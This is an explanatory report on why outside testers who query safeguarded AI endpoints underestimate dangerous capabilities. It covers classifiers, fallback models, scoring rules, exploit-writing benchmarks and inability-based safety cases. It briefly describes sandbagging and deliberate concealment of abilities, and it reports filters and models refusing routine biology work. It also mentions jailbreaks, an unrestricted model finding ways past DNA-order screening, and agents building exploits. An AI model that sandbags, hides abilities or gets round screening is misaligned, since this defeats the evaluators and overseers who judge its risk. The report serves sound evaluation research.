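# Underestimating AI capabilities when outsiders can only query safeguarded models

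## What an outside evaluator queries, and what the test is meant to show

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations in June 2026, outside testers asked it to design genetic sequences that would evade the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders, and the launch version refused. A refusal scores zero, the same as not knowing how to do the task, so the testers could not tell whether the model was capable of it.

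SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, was able to measure capabilities that refusals would have hidden because OpenAI lent it a version of the model that does not refuse, along with the safeguarded one. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version without refusals set a new high score and, on the large majority of attempts, found a known but inconvenient way past one commercial screening program. Most outside evaluators don't have access to a second version like this.

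These tests look for a *dangerous capability*, an ability that could do serious harm if used, such as writing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or guiding weapons work. AI companies run them before a release and call in non-profits and government institutes to run more. Other researchers test models that are already on sale. They query a *safeguarded endpoint*, the model as the public reaches it, with all its safeguards active. A *safeguard* is anything a developer adds to stop a model giving harmful help, from training it to decline certain requests to limiting who may use it. A score from such an endpoint reflects both the model and its safeguards. A test that misses a capability the model has produces a *false negative*. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect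 that giving evaluators deeper access would reduce false negatives, among other benefits.

### The path of a request

A tester might send a question about growing a virus to a commercial model through its API, the interface programs use to send requests and receive replies. The question then passes through a series of stages, which companies arrange differently.

The provider may place its own standing instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of the evaluator's question. These set the model's role and can tell it to avoid whole subjects. The evaluator often can't see this text or tell whether it had an effect, and gets only a vaguer answer or none. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt in the minimum a company could disclose, because an evaluator who has read it can check whether a failure to answer came from an instruction or from a gap in knowledge.

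A *classifier*, a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests or replies and can block them, then checks the question. Anthropic runs such checks on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models. If the classifier blocks the question, the main model never answers it, and what the tester sees depends on the company. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on Fable 5, describes a technically successful reply that contains no text, with a refusal label and usually a category such as "bio" or "cyber". Legitimate life-science work can also trigger the biology category. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that OpenAI sometimes holds a request for a further automated check, so the tester notices a delay before getting either the answer or a notice that the content can't be shown. Under OpenAI's *Safety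 checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 or a later model repeatedly reach high risk thresholds receives an error and a warning email. An evaluator who sends several hundred hazardous questions in an afternoon looks much like the customers this rule is meant to catch.

Some providers give no explanation when they block a request. *FUSE* (2026) tested twelve models on dangerous requests and found that between zero and 78.6 per cent of replies were empty, depending on the model, which the paper attributes to silent filtering by the provider. Filters can also cause most of the refusals that a tester would attribute to the model. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that one set-up built on GPT-5.5 left 60 per cent of routine biology tasks undone when the testers framed them as part of a biosecurity evaluation. In two-thirds of those cases, the API filter had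 stopped the request before the model could respond.

A question that isn't blocked reaches the model, which may itself decline the task because of its training. This is a *refusal* in the strict sense. The term is ambiguous, since Anthropic's "refusal" label marks a classifier's block, and many researchers use the word for both. The distinction matters in practice because a company can quickly switch off a classifier for a tester while leaving the refusal training unchanged.

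Refusals are not always easy to recognise. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters off. On the task of evading DNA screening, the model refused wholly or partly in 23 per cent of attempts, yet typically still gave a partly correct answer. In a protein-design exercise, it would decline, propose a more innocent alternative, and then work through enough of that alternative to meet criteria for the original task. It is harder to spot when the model withholds knowledge without refusing. SecureBio's experts found that it often steered risky questions towards general concepts and left out the practical detail, and a grader who sees only the finished text could easily mistake this for poor knowledge.

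A classifier may also check the output as the model writes it. If the classifier stops the answer partway, the tester sees only a fragment, which Anthropic advises developers to discard.

Some blocked requests go to a weaker model, which answers in place of the one the tester asked for. This is called *fallback*, and it gives the tester a complete, fluent answer from the wrong model. On Anthropic's API, customers choose whether to use fallback and can name up to three substitutes. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting requests that its cybersecurity checks flag, with the answering model shown in the request logs. Anthropic's response names the model that produced it, so a careful tester can catch the switch. But for about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system can send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute, without the marker that normally shows where one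 model took over from another. The tester can then detect the switch only from the model name and the usage record. The evaluation tool published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lets testers name fallback models and records a content-filter stop when every one of them declines a question. Anyone who turns fallback on and reports the total as Fable 5's score is reporting a blend of Fable 5 and, at the time of that documentation, Claude Opus 4.8.

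### What a model can do, tends to do, and lets people get

A model may have the knowledge to rescue a failing virus culture but refuse nine times in ten to explain how, and a classifier may block the question as well. The knowledge is a capability, while the refusals reflect a tendency that comes from training and may shift with different wording. The capability, the tendency and the classifier all affect what a member of the public can get from the finished product.

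*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates capability from tendency in a similar way. Tests for misalignment assess whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended, while tests for dangerous capability assess what it could enable a particular person or group, or the model itself, to accomplish. An obedient model can still be dangerous if its user wants to cause harm. CSIS also argues that a skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on causing harm. *Uplift*, how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, is therefore a more relevant measure than a score on a set of questions. The same model may provide very little uplift to a novice and rather more to a well-equipped laboratory.

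Testers can't observe a model's capability directly, only its performance. They therefore try to get the best performance the model is capable of through prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training, a process called *elicitation*. Companies sometimes help with this. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, received a guide from OpenAI to setting up Codex, the company's coding software, for outside assessors. Poor elicitation produces false negatives even where no safeguard interferes. So does *sandbagging*, in which a model scores below its ability on a test, either by its own strategy or because someone trained it to. Sandbagging is harder to detect than a refusal, which is visible in the reply, because a sandbagged answer looks like any other wrong answer.

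### Two questions with opposite scoring

A tester may want to know how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, or how dangerous it is to the public now, with them in place. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues call the first test a pre-mitigation evaluation and the second a post-mitigation evaluation. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), they argue that companies should publish the results of both.

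A refusal of a hazardous prompt is a success on a test of safeguards but missing data on a test of knowledge. SecureBio's BioTIER tests safeguards with 542 prompts, some of which a public model should refuse and some of which it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, after its limited release, refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts and answered 99 per cent of the safe ones; the best performers refuse over 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found a spread of more than 90 percentage points across 52 models on the prompts that models should refuse. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about high-concern human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 per cent of the questions, yet on the few it answered it did better than the pre-release GPT-5.5, which refused almost none. Those few may have been easier, so this doesn't prove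 that Opus 4 knew more, but it does show that a raw total would be a poor measure of what it knew.

A safeguarded endpoint suits the question about present danger because it is what the public uses, blocks and substitutions included. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on the danger, as Bowen and colleagues point out, because people keep inventing *jailbreaks* (inputs written to get round safeguards) and no tester can try them all. Tests with safeguards switched off can also fail to answer this question. SecureBio could draw no clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse in deployment because OpenAI had switched off the classifiers for the test.

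Querying an endpoint is least informative about the underlying model when the endpoint refuses most consistently. If a model lacks dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues judge it likely safe to release, even with its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) published. If it has those capabilities and refuses reliably, they would consider selling restricted access through an API but would not release the weights. Because both models refuse, an evaluator with no other access can't tell which one they are testing, although the two should be handled very differently.

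### Why anyone wants the capability figure

Harm comes from what people actually obtain from a model, so testing the deployed product is largely the right way to judge today's exposure. A capability figure alone overstates that exposure. The case for measuring capability anyway depends on how easily the safeguards can be removed.

Safeguards sometimes fail under attack. Bowen and colleagues note that jailbreaks have kept succeeding across different models, and that customers allowed to fine-tune a model through an API have gotten past the moderation meant to police this. SecureBio found that an innocent-sounding framing could weaken GPT-5.5's refusals, even without a concerted attempt to jailbreak it. Thieves or insiders may also take the weights, which would let them run the model without the company's classifiers and train away its refusals.

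Developers also relax safeguards on purpose. In a *trusted access programme*, vetted users get a model with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI has an invitation-only one for security researchers who need more permissive models. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block what Anthropic calls "Mythos-level capabilities", and Claude Mythos 5 comes without the classifiers that Anthropic built into Fable 5. A score taken from Fable 5 through its classifiers is weak evidence of the capabilities available to a Mythos 5 user.

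Under its own Preparedness Framework, OpenAI places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if the model can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Both conditions depend on what the model can do, not on how often the public version refuses, so a tester who mistakes refusals for inability could place a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

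Underestimating a model's capabilities is most harmful when the case for releasing it is an *inability argument*, the claim that a model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on safeguards, but it fails if the test was a false negative. The risk is greater because developers may make a system decline certain tasks for the general public once it appears very capable in a field such as hacking or biology, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. The public models that refuse most are therefore likely to include the ones their developers had most reason to worry about, so a low score from one of them deserves less trust than the same score from a model that tried every question.

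### The forms of access

How far a tester can get past the safeguards depends on the access the company grants. A tester with only the public interface faces all the safeguards described above, and rate limits can leave too few samples for a reliable result. Turning the classifiers off removes the blocks and substitutions, but the trained refusals remain. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 this way, and its experts reported that refusals in their own specialities made it hard to establish the full extent of the model's knowledge.

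A *helpful-only model* is a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. SecureBio and METR both call the version of GPT-5.6 Sol they received "railfree". Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they may have to build a helpful-only version specially for the test, as Bowen and colleagues note. Charnock and colleagues still class access to such a model as black-box, since the evaluator only sends questions and reads replies. They add that seeing the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers can help distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real limit in capability.

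*Fine-tuning access* also lets the evaluator train the model further on their own examples, with or without seeing its weights. The evaluator can then try to remove refusals directly, or train the model towards its best performance on the task in question. Charnock and colleagues consider this access especially valuable for models that customers can modify, because any determined customer could do the same.

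## How blocked answers turn into a low score

When a safeguard blocks some of a model's replies, the tester has to decide how to score them. That decision can change the same model's score by tens of percentage points.

Take an invented test with made-up numbers. A tester puts 100 hazardous questions to a safeguarded endpoint. The safeguards block 40 of them. The model answers the other 60 and gets 54 right. The tester could report any of these figures:

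| What the tester does with the 40 blocked questions | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 54 of 100 | 54% |
| Leaves them out | 54 of 60 | 90% |
| Lets a weaker fallback model answer them, and it gets 24 right | 78 of 100 | 78% |
| Allows for every possibility, from none right to all right | 54 to 94 of 100 | 54% to 94% |

The scores in the table all come from one formula. Let *b* be the blocked share of the questions, *a* the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, and *u* the accuracy it would have had on the blocked ones. With nothing blocked, the model would score (1 − *b*)*a* + *bu*, which here is 0.54 + 0.4*u*. The tester knows *a* and *b* but hasn't observed *u*, so each row makes a different assumption about it. Counting blocks as failures sets *u* to zero. Leaving them out sets it to 0.9, the same as *a*. Fallback uses 0.6, taken from another model. The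 last row allows any value from 0 to 1.

### What each rule is good for

Counting blocks as failures can be justified. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, marks refusals, unreadable replies and missing outputs as wrong. This keeps the number of questions the same for every model and stops a model from gaining by declining the hard ones. If the model in the invented test had also declined the six questions it got wrong, for example, its answered-only score would have risen from 90 to 100 per cent. Marking refusals as wrong makes sense for a licensing exam, or for finding out what the public gets today. As an estimate of what a model knows, it is an extreme guess, because it assumes the model would have missed every blocked question. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), which hides benchmark questions inside stories, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by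 one model. The paper concludes that any leaderboard that scores refusals as failures is also implicitly ranking models by how well they get past filters.

When evaluators leave out blocked questions, the score means little without the number of questions scored, since 90 per cent could be 90 of 100 or 54 of 60. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) makes this point about tests for social bias, where evaluators often discard refusals before scoring, and recommends reporting the refusal rate for each group studied. The equivalent for a biology test would be a refusal rate for each topic.

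The fallback figure of 78 per cent describes neither model on its own, though it may be a fair estimate of the performance a customer would get. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) reported a clearly labelled score of this kind in *DISCERN*, a benchmark of data analysis in the life sciences. When Claude Fable 5 did not complete a task, they used Claude Opus 5's recorded result instead. Fable 5 completed only two of the 22 hypothesis-writing tasks, so the combined score on that part of the benchmark is almost entirely Opus 5's. They kept the version that scores refusals as zero in a separate file, on the grounds that it measures something other than competence on the tasks attempted.

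Without further assumptions, the data support only the bounds of 54 to 94 per cent. The width of this range always equals the share of questions blocked. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models used as graders, reports similar worst-case bounds beside its answered-only estimates, and they are wide wherever refusals are common. A tester may want to narrow a 40-point range, and could do so by assuming that the stronger model knows at least as much as its weaker fallback, which raises the lower bound to 78 per cent. This assumption is plausible for general knowledge but less certain for hazardous knowledge, because developers sometimes remove dangerous material from newer models' training data. A tester who reports the narrower range should state the assumption next to it.

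### Why the answered questions are a poor sample

The 90 per cent score on the 60 answered questions would be a fair estimate for all 100 if the safeguards blocked questions at random. But safeguards block questions by subject, and in a test of dangerous knowledge they are most likely to block the questions about dangerous topics. If the 60 answered questions were about ordinary laboratory technique and the 40 blocked ones were about making a pathogen more dangerous, the 90 per cent would measure knowledge of general biology.

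Accuracy on the answered questions can be higher or lower than accuracy on the full set. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) offers a simple account in which each question has two scores, one for how likely the model is to refuse it and one for how likely the model is to get it wrong, with some correlation between them. At zero correlation, the answered questions are representative. As the correlation rises, the model refuses more of the questions it would have missed, so accuracy on the rest overstates accuracy on the full set. The paper studies models that decline when they are unsure, where a positive correlation is the goal. A filter that reacts to topics isn't designed to produce one, and it may well block questions the model finds easy, in which case 90 per cent is too low.

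Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that Fable 5 lost marks on 258 questions in one set of medical exam questions, 222 of them because it refused to answer. Three other models all answered 215 of those 258 correctly, so most of the missing answers were probably within Fable 5's reach. On two other question sets, all three models answered correctly a much smaller share of the questions Fable 5 missed.

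Huang and colleagues rated the difficulty of each task by how badly eight other models did on it, on a scale where 1 is hardest. The tasks Fable 5 refused averaged 0.31 and those it answered averaged 0.26, a difference that chance could easily produce. Huang and colleagues warn that the lack of a significant difference doesn't make the refused tasks a random sample. Fable 5 refused all ten tasks that involved checking protein data, which were easy for the other models, and answered all four in a much harder branch of genetics.

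Answered-only scores can also fall when a tester improves elicitation. Suppose the tester in the invented test rewords the prompts, 20 more questions get past the filter, and the model gets 14 of those right. It has now given 68 correct answers instead of 54, but its answered-only score has fallen from 90 to 85 per cent, so a tester who picks the best prompt by that score would go back to the worse one. *JudgeSense* describes how rewording can change whether a model answers at all, which means the set of answered questions depends partly on the wording. Comparisons between models have a similar flaw. Okonkwo and colleagues compared Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all of them, so the models were scored on different questions. Scoring every model on only the questions Fable 5 answered would have been fairer, but would still have left the refused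 ones unmeasured.

### Blocks in long tasks

Many tests of dangerous capability require a long piece of work instead of a single answer. An *agent*, a model that runs in a loop and uses tools such as a code editor, may need dozens of steps to find a software flaw and exploit it. A safeguard can block any of these steps, so even a small chance of a block at each one compounds over the run. For example, if each step has an independent 2 per cent chance of being blocked and one block ends the run, the chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. If the model would succeed in 60 per cent of uninterrupted runs, the tester would record a success rate of 0.60 × 0.36, or about 22 per cent.

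| Steps in the task | Runs with no block | Recorded success (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 49% |
| 25 | 60% | 36% |
| 50 | 36% | 22% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% |
| 200 | 2% | 1% |

The same arithmetic appears in research on how agents fail through their own mistakes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the chance of surviving *T* steps as (1 − ε)^*T*, where ε is the chance of failing at each step. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, points out that a constant risk gives every agent a half-life, the task length at which half its attempts have failed. At a 2 per cent risk per step, blocks alone produce a half-life of about 34 steps. The risks from blocks and mistakes add up, so an agent whose own mistakes would give it a half-life of 100 steps would appear to have a half-life of about 26 steps behind this filter. Success falls as tasks get longer with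 or without the filter, so a tester can easily attribute the whole decline to the model.

Real agents follow the formula only roughly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured nine models and found that success fell geometrically with the number of steps. *Beyond pass@1*, which covered more than 23,000 runs, often found a steeper fall, apparently because one early mistake makes later ones more likely. For one model, the formula predicted 33 per cent success on long tasks, but it managed only 22 per cent. Ord has since withdrawn the idea that the risk per step is constant and now thinks it falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a single run of each task can't settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve.

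Blocks are rarely spread evenly across tasks, which makes the loss smaller. If half the tasks carry a 4 per cent risk at each step and the other half carry none, the average is still 2 per cent, but about 56 per cent of runs get through 50 steps without a block, and the recorded success rate is 34 per cent instead of 22. The loss is smaller again if the agent can rephrase a blocked request and carry on. If the provider suspends the account after repeated flags, the score drops further because every later run fails too.

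Discarding the interrupted runs recovers the true 60 per cent only if blocks are equally likely to interrupt runs that would have succeeded and runs that would have failed. They probably aren't, because a run that gets stuck while exploring the target never reaches the step where a filter would detect an exploit. The remaining runs will then include too large a share of failures, and the corrected score will still be too low.

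### What successes and failures prove

If a model writes a working exploit once under fair conditions, it is able to write one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such demonstrations as a lower bound on capability. Failure doesn't give an upper bound, because better prompts, more tools or further training might have produced a success. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. When another team built better *scaffolding*, the software and tools wrapped around a model, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts. Poor elicitation is harder to allow for than blocked answers, because testers can count visible blocks and work out how wide the bounds must be.

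*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes the asymmetry by proving that a system can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability. Behavioural tests therefore give no upper bound on a system's abilities unless it cooperates, however much effort goes into prompting it. The argument is mainly about deliberate concealment, but a safeguarded endpoint isn't cooperating either, because its developer built it to withhold some answers.

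A failed attempt is evidence that a model can't do a task, but safeguard blocks weaken that evidence. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do a certain task. Without safeguards, a capable model succeeds nine times in ten, and an incapable one never does. After one failure without safeguards, the tester should put the chance that the model is capable at about 9 per cent. If safeguards block 40 per cent of attempts and the tester records those as ordinary failures, the chance after one failure is about 32 per cent. At the block rate in *EnigmaForge*, 585 of 600 attempts, one failure lowers the chance only from 50 to about 49 per cent.

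Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model's failures could support a conclusion about misuse, but only if the evaluators are better than any attacker at eliciting dangerous abilities. They might be if they had something attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune or a model without safety training, and if the developer kept the weights from being stolen. Even fine-tuning wouldn't help elicit abilities beyond anything humans have shown, because there would be no examples to train on. An outsider querying a safeguarded endpoint is far from meeting this condition, because the public has the same access with more people and more time, and customers in a trusted access programme have better access.

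### Inability arguments and release thresholds

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rest on inability arguments tied to capability thresholds. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defined inability arguments as claims about what a system can't do even when nobody tries to prevent it, and reported that developers were already relying mainly on such arguments.

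A low score from a safeguarded endpoint is not sound evidence of inability, because the developer is trying to stop the model from showing the ability. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes what a sound inability argument requires. Specialists first work out how people could cause serious harm with the system if it had no restrictions, then design tasks that anyone following those routes would have to manage. The system must fail these tasks even after being fine-tuned to do them, and there must be good reason to think that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities. Testing through a public endpoint skips nearly all of these steps.

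Suppose a company's policy requires strict precautions once a model gets 75 per cent of the questions in the invented test right. The model scores well below that threshold if blocks count as failures, and above it under the answered-only and fallback rules. Because the bounds fall on either side of the threshold, the test doesn't settle whether the precautions are required. A company that publishes only the 54 per cent has in effect decided the question by its choice of scoring rule, perhaps without noticing.

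In the *o1 system card*, the safety report issued with its o1 model in December 2024, OpenAI described its dangerous-capability tests as a lower bound, since more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding might bring out more than testers had seen. The same tests fed into the model's risk ratings, and at the time OpenAI allowed a model's release only if it was rated "medium" or below with its safeguards in place. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi agreed with OpenAI's caveat but objected that "what you need, when determining whether a model is safe, is an upper bound!" The post also quotes findings from METR, which judged about 70 per cent of o1's failures on long tasks to be probably spurious, some of them because the model misused its tools, and didn't regard its own result as a good upper bound.

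In its card, OpenAI partly answers this by saying that testing before release has limits and that it also relies on releasing models in stages and watching how people use them. This works for harms that build up slowly enough for someone to notice, but less well for a mistake that can't be undone, which is the case that worried thezvi.

The card also shows how a safeguard can lower a capability rating. Nine experts held 42 conversations about radiological and nuclear weapons with a version of o1 that had no refusal training, and OpenAI's process rated ten of the conversations "medium" risk. The safeguarded version refused every prompt rated medium or high, and OpenAI rated o1 "low" for its capability to help create such weapons. That rating may be reasonable for the released product, but it is misleading as a measure of what o1 knows. OpenAI also rated o1 "low" for cybersecurity, based on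 the safeguarded version solving 13 per cent of professional-level hacking challenges. The card does not report how often the model refused during those challenges. There may have been no refusals, and OpenAI attributed the model's weaker performance than its predecessor's to poorer instruction-following, but outsiders cannot check.

Bowen and colleagues think that regulators can accept lower bounds if they keep conservative margins, and that the uncertainty makes tests without safeguards more necessary. The margin is hard to choose. Barnett and Thiergart observe that protection must go beyond what a model has demonstrated, but that nobody can be certain how far. A test without safeguards removes the part of the margin that comes from blocks, which is 40 points in the invented test.

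In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris, who predicted that within a year developers would no longer be able to argue that their models are safe because they can't do dangerous things. Once a developer concedes that a model is dangerous, attention moves to whether the safeguards hold, so underestimating capabilities matters mainly for the models and subjects where the developer still claims inability.

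### When the bias does no harm

Sometimes the choice of rule makes no difference. If the company in the invented test had set its threshold at 50 per cent, even the lowest possible score would exceed it, and the strict precautions would apply whatever the 40 blocked answers might have been. Blocks also matter little when they are rare and the score is high under every rule. For example, a model that answers 98 of 100 questions and gets 96 right has bounds of 96 to 98 per cent, and that difference is unlikely to affect any decision.

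Blocked answers also cause no problem when the tester claims only a lower bound. "The model answered at least 54 of these 100 questions correctly" is true however many answers the filters blocked. But lower bounds alone can't rank two models. If a new model scores at least 54 per cent and its predecessor at least 70, the new one may still be more capable.

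## The same model tested with safeguards on and off

A tester can avoid guessing about blocked answers by running the same model on the same tasks twice, once with its safeguards active and once with some of them off. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with the filters off, under OpenAI's trusted access programme, and none with OpenAI's default filters on.

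Each task starts from a real software flaw that the maintainers have since fixed. There are 520 in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the kernel (the core of the operating system) of Linux. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to build an exploit that runs code it has no permission to run. It proves success by submitting a secret string that only such code could read. A second AI agent then checks the record of the run to make sure the exploit used the flaw provided and not an easier one nearby. Each model had one two-hour attempt at each task.

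With the filters on, OpenAI's system blocked the agent in 88.2 per cent of cases before it had used any tools. In the rest, the agent got an average of 4.4 requests through, never moved beyond surveying the target, and made no progress towards an exploit. The blocked share was in effect 100 per cent, so the worst-case bounds from the previous section run from none of the tasks to all 898. A tester could learn nothing from the filtered runs about what GPT-5.5 could do. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved four tasks, so an outsider comparing it with the public GPT-5.5 would have ranked the much weaker model higher.

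The filtered runs do show that a customer who pasted these prompts into the product would have got no help with an exploit. Wang and colleagues used only their default prompts for this part, so a more persistent customer might have got further.

The unfiltered figure of 120 also depends on how the test was set up and scored. GPT-5.5 ran code without permission on 210 tasks, but on 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one provided, which didn't count. It also ran out of time on 36 per cent of tasks. But the target software's own standard defences were off in the main runs, and when Wang and colleagues switched them back on, GPT-5.5 could complete only 21 of its 120 exploits.

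Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the paper's authors. The academic authors designed the benchmark and the method, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access and helped with some experiments. Anthropic ran the tests of two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT-5.5 results with and without filters both suit OpenAI, which can point to a capable model and to filters that work. The secret string makes a success hard to fake, but other researchers can't repeat the unfiltered test unless OpenAI grants them the same access.

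### What lowered scores with the filters off

The failures that remained after the filters were removed are harder to interpret than a complete block. The table gives the unfiltered results for all seven models and what Wang and colleagues found in the run records.

| Model | Tasks solved (of 898) | Average time per task | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 102 minutes | Kept solving new tasks well past two hours in a longer test |
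| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 70 minutes | Solved none with default filters on |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 104 minutes | 36 refusals |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 67 minutes | Almost no gain from a six-hour limit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 76 minutes | Often gave up early |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 14 minutes | Often gave up early |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 118 minutes | 23 refusals |

GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 refused some tasks on safety grounds, but few enough to limit the effect on their scores. If GPT-5.4 had solved the 36 tasks it refused at the same rate as the others, it would have gained about two exploits. Even if it had solved all 36, its total would have risen from 54 to 90, still well short of GPT-5.5. Under the same extreme assumption, GLM-5.1's total would have risen from 4 to 27, moving it from last place to fourth.

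Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6, but it solved only 7 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, and ran code without permission on only 9, compared with 36. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 frequently decided that nobody could exploit the flaw, and stopped. Its average run cost $3.40, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6. Part of the gap between the models may come from the settings, because Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum effort level and Opus 4.7 ran one step below. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit, in which case Opus 4.7 was right to stop early. We can't tell from the score whether a model lacks the skill or gives up too soon.

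Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published in June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, shows a similar drop between generations. In a test of how much models can speed up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.8 averaged a speed-up of about 33 times, while the older Opus 4.7 averaged 51. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of improvements, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 had the ability but used it less consistently. It could see this because it ran each model about 30 times. *ExploitGym* allowed one attempt per task, so a model's best attempt can't be compared with its typical one.

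Testers can also prompt a model to continue. On ExploitBench, another test of exploit-writing, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 once normally and once with software that told it to keep trying whenever it stopped short. With these messages, its average rose from 10.44 to 10.75 of the benchmark's 16 stages. The gain was small, but Mythos 5 rarely gives up, and the effect could be larger for a model that quits after 14 minutes.

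### The proposal to publish both figures

Outsiders can make this kind of comparison only when a developer cooperates. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed that developers publish the results themselves, including how capable the model is without its safeguards, how often the released version refuses dangerous requests, and how well the safeguards hold up under attack. If the details would be hazardous to publish, a developer could state only whether the model had crossed a threshold and give the full results in confidence to a government institute.

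Few developers came close at the time. OpenAI did the most, publishing side-by-side results for o1 before and after safeguards, including the weapons tests described in the previous section. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not say how often they refused, and gave no results for the released models. Google published only safeguarded results for Gemini 1.5 and reported that refusals had become more frequent, but gave no rate. Meta described its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence. It ran its hacking tests on models "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues noticed that these still refused some requests. Outside evaluators, including METR and the British government's institute, worked mainly with safeguarded models.

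Bowen and colleagues couldn't get unsafeguarded versions either, so they looked for questions the safeguards wouldn't block. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, written to test knowledge relevant to weapons but bland enough for models to answer, and the models refused almost none of them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests of the kind a would-be attacker might send, and kept the 39 that a safety filter rated unsafe.

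| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Three of the four models refused dangerous requests about equally often, but one of the three knew considerably more chemistry than the other two. A tester who used only the open-ended requests would have missed this. The exercise was small, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) describes its pass marks as arbitrary. Answering multiple-choice questions accurately is also not the same as being able to help someone make a weapon. The method worked because models of that period almost never refused such questions. It would give incomplete results for Fable 5, which refused many medical exam questions.

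One objection to testing both ways is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the model either can't do the dangerous thing or reliably refuses to, the other measurement hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues reply that having both results helps with planning, because refusal rates show whether the safeguards are ready for a more capable successor, and capability results show what would happen if the safeguards failed.

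They also concede that a company that builds a version without refusals has created something worth stealing, but argue that strict access controls can contain the risk.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic's 2026 releases go further than anything in that survey because two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, are the same model with the same weights. Fable 5 has additional classifiers for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and a few other subjects. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 takes over when those classifiers block a request. Any difference between their scores should therefore come from the classifiers and the fallback.

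Anthropic gives scores for both forms on only four of the benchmarks in the card's summary table, and on three of them the scores are nearly identical. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, Mythos 5 scored 80.3 per cent and Fable 5 scored 80 per cent. The results were just as close on an easier version of that test and on a test of operating a computer.

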